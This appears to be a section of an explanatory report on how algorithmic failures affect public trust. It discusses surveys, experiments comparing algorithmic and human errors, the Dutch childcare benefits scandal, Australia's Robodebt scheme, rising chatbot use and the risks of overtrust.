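### Why the surveys cannot show the cause

In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so many people may have had a different technology in mind the second time. They may also have lost confidence after using AI and seeing its mistakes, which is the explanation Gillespie and colleagues favour. Either could have happened without a scandal at a hospital or a police force.

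In the UK, concern about AI in welfare decisions rose from 44% to 59% in two years, but fewer than one in five people had heard of this use, so few can have been reacting to a failure they knew about. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats the changes between its two surveys as only indicative, because the surveys sampled different people in different ways.

To show that a failure reduced trust, researchers would need to question the same people before and after it, and compare them with similar people who had not heard about it. Researchers seldom have enough warning of a failure to do this. In experiments, they avoid the problem by using a made-up failure.

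### The same mistake by a machine and by a person

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one, people read that most of Michigan's disability benefit calculations had turned out to be wrong. Half of them read that an algorithm had done the calculations, and half that a person had. They then imagined that their own state used an algorithm, or a person, and rated how likely they were to apply if they needed the money. Other experiments used different services:

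| Rating, on a scale from 1 to 7 | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Reluctance to apply for family benefits | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Reluctance to use a consumer protection agency | 4.36 | 3.56 |
| Trust in a police department | 2.52 | 4.02 |

The police result is the most striking, because participants read about a mistake by a police department in Pennsylvania and then rated a department in Rhode Island.

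None of these four experiments had a group that read about no failure. Some participants may already have disliked the idea of an algorithm handling their claim, and the design cannot separate that dislike from the effect of reading about a failure. The participants also only imagined applying, and someone who needs the money for rent may apply anyway.

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by showing that people think algorithms resemble one another much more than humans do. When the researchers told participants that algorithms differ from one another, the gap in expected errors shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19. They describe the original reaction as overgeneralising, since government agencies mostly use different systems. But when several institutions use the same model, a failure at one is good evidence about the others, and people are right to generalise from it.

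People may also become more forgiving as AI becomes ordinary. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, told 594 people about a college that tested its admissions process on old applications. Either an officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of the 30 students who later dropped out. Participants rated how serious the error was on a six-point scale. Among those told that people normally did this job, the average rating was 5.01 for the algorithm's error and 4.23 for the officer's. Among those told that algorithms normally did it, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60. The gap fell by more than half, but reading a sentence about what is normal is a weak substitute for years of living with such systems.

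In a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that participants held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by staff. Participants held public bodies less responsible when an outside company had developed the algorithm. That gives agencies a reason to buy software instead of building it, even if they understand the bought software less well.

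### Disclosure, human oversight and appeals

The two groups in Longoni's experiments read almost the same text, except that one version had the words "an algorithm" where the other had "a person". An agency that admits an algorithm was at fault may therefore lose more trust than one that blames an employee, which gives it a motive not to disclose the algorithm's role.

Human oversight restored confidence in one of the experiments. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the likelihood of further wrong benefit calculations at 5.39 for an algorithm, 4.60 for a person, and 4.30 for an algorithm overseen by a person. The participants had no evidence that the overseer was competent. Real reviewers miss many mistakes and sometimes add their own, so an institution could win back trust by appointing a reviewer who doesn't make its decisions more accurate.

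The evidence on appeals is weaker because it comes from asking people what would reassure them, and people often misjudge how they will feel. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65% said that a way to appeal against AI decisions would make them more comfortable, and 72% said the same of laws and regulation. A benefits agency could test the effect of appeals by offering a random half of refused applicants a phone call with someone who can change the decision, then asking both halves a month later whether they would apply again.

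### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two benefits scandals are the usual real-world examples of automation destroying trust. Neither involved anything like a language model.

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance and used a scoring model to help select applications for checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The harshest part was a rule that staff applied afterwards. If a parent had received €10,000 and could not document €200 of her own contribution, the office could demand all €10,000 back.

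DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch childcare benefit scandal concluded, "A government that does not see people loses trust." The tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

The number of victims is still disputed. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports a newspaper's finding that at least 20,000 of them were not real victims. Each received €30,000 or more, so the mistake would have cost at least €600 million. If the finding is right, there were about 24,000 real victims, close to the estimate of 26,000 parents in VU Amsterdam's *Restoring public trust in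 the Dutch Tax Administration*.

*A longitudinal study of decreased trust during the corona pandemic* reports that the share of the Dutch population that trusted the government fell from 69% when the pandemic began to 29% a year and a half later. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, in the middle of that period, but the same period included lockdowns, curfews and a long struggle to form a new government. The starting figure was also probably high because people tend to rally behind leaders in a crisis. The scandal may explain some of the fall, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

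Some evidence suggests that these failures do not erode public trust. The Loop's *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* asks why the scandal did not taint the prime minister, Mark Rutte, whose party won the election two months after his cabinet resigned. Voters may have blamed the tax office more than him, or cared more about the pandemic. The parents probably lost far more trust than the average voter, but they are too small a group to change the results of a national poll much. VU Amsterdam's project is using interviews, social media analysis and theatre dialogues to study how to restore trust. These methods can explain what people feel but not measure how much trust they lost.

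### Robodebt in Australia

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the rest. Her yearly income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would assign her A$1,000 of income for every fortnight in which she reported none, and she would have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

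The scheme raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom paid some or all of the money. A royal commission condemned it in 2023 as unfair and illegal. The commission heard many accounts of fear and distress, but testimony from those who came forward cannot show how far trust fell among everyone affected, or how many people later went without benefits they were entitled to. Comparing later claims by people who did and did not receive a false debt would provide better evidence.

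Both governments ignored complaints for years and made people prove their innocence. A more capable AI system could have spotted that the woman's income stopped halfway through the year, but it would not have made officials answer her letters.

### Distrust alongside rising use

Failures do not appear to be driving Americans away from AI, since their use of it is rising. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21% between April and November 2025, while the share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. The 2024 question asked whether people had *ever* used one, which should have produced a higher figure, so the change in wording cannot explain the rise.

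*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, such as understanding a laboratory result. Even among people more concerned than excited about AI, 21% did. Fewer people may use chatbots for money questions. In the two-year-old UK survey, only 8% had used a language model for guidance on matters such as tax or legal disputes.

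People can use a chatbot without trusting it much. Healthcare Dive reports that in an earlier Pew survey, only 18% of those who got health information from chatbots rated it as very or extremely accurate, while nearly half found chatbots very convenient. A person can ask a chatbot about a rash and then check with a pharmacist. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a poll in which about eight in ten US adults had sought health information from a doctor or other professional in the past year, and about three in ten from AI.

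In Gillespie's survey, the correlation between individuals' trust and use was 0.48, so trust accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in use. Rising use is therefore good evidence that people are not abandoning AI in general, but it is poor evidence that they accept AI in decisions about them. A Medicare patient whose injection falls under WISeR cannot choose a different reviewer, and 63% of people in the UK survey were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives.

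### Too much trust

People can also trust AI too much. Two-thirds of the employees in the Melbourne study said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. Over three-quarters of the students said they had felt unable to complete their work without it. These figures are self-reported and could be too low, since some people may hide such habits.

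In healthcare, too much trust can delay treatment. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, 15% of US adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. ChatGPT Health did badly at this judgement in a test of difficult emergencies. Of those who use chatbots for health, 95% find the information at least somewhat helpful. But chatbot users in the British experiment did no better than other people, so users may be satisfied with a wrong answer.

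A campaign to raise trust in AI in general would help some people and harm others. Telling people where a particular system fails would be more useful. A patient who knows that a chatbot handles strokes well but underrates breathing problems can follow its advice about a stroke, but call an ambulance for trouble breathing even if the chatbot doesn't advise it.

### When people stay away

Distrust does the most damage when people avoid the service as well as the software. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. If distrust of the AI kept away 10% of the women who would otherwise have attended, and their risk of cancer was average, screening would find only about 72% of the cancers in the whole group, fewer than without AI. The benefit would disappear once about 8% stayed away. Nothing suggests that Swedish women did this.

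When people avoid an institution, its software can also become less accurate. Someone who avoids banks builds up no record of repayments, so a scoring model has little data about her if she later applies for a mortgage, and she may have to use a more expensive lender. If people in a district stop reporting burglaries because they distrust the police, software that assigns patrols from those reports will rate the district as safer than it is. Victims there then get less protection, which gives them another reason not to call the police.

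Institutions can watch for signs of declining trust without asking people about it directly. A hospital that first introduces AI in only some clinics can compare missed appointments in those clinics with those in the rest. A police force can compare the number of burglaries reported to it with the number residents describe in an anonymous crime survey. Both should break the figures down by ethnic group and income, since an average could hide a sharp fall in trust among the people with most reason to be wary.
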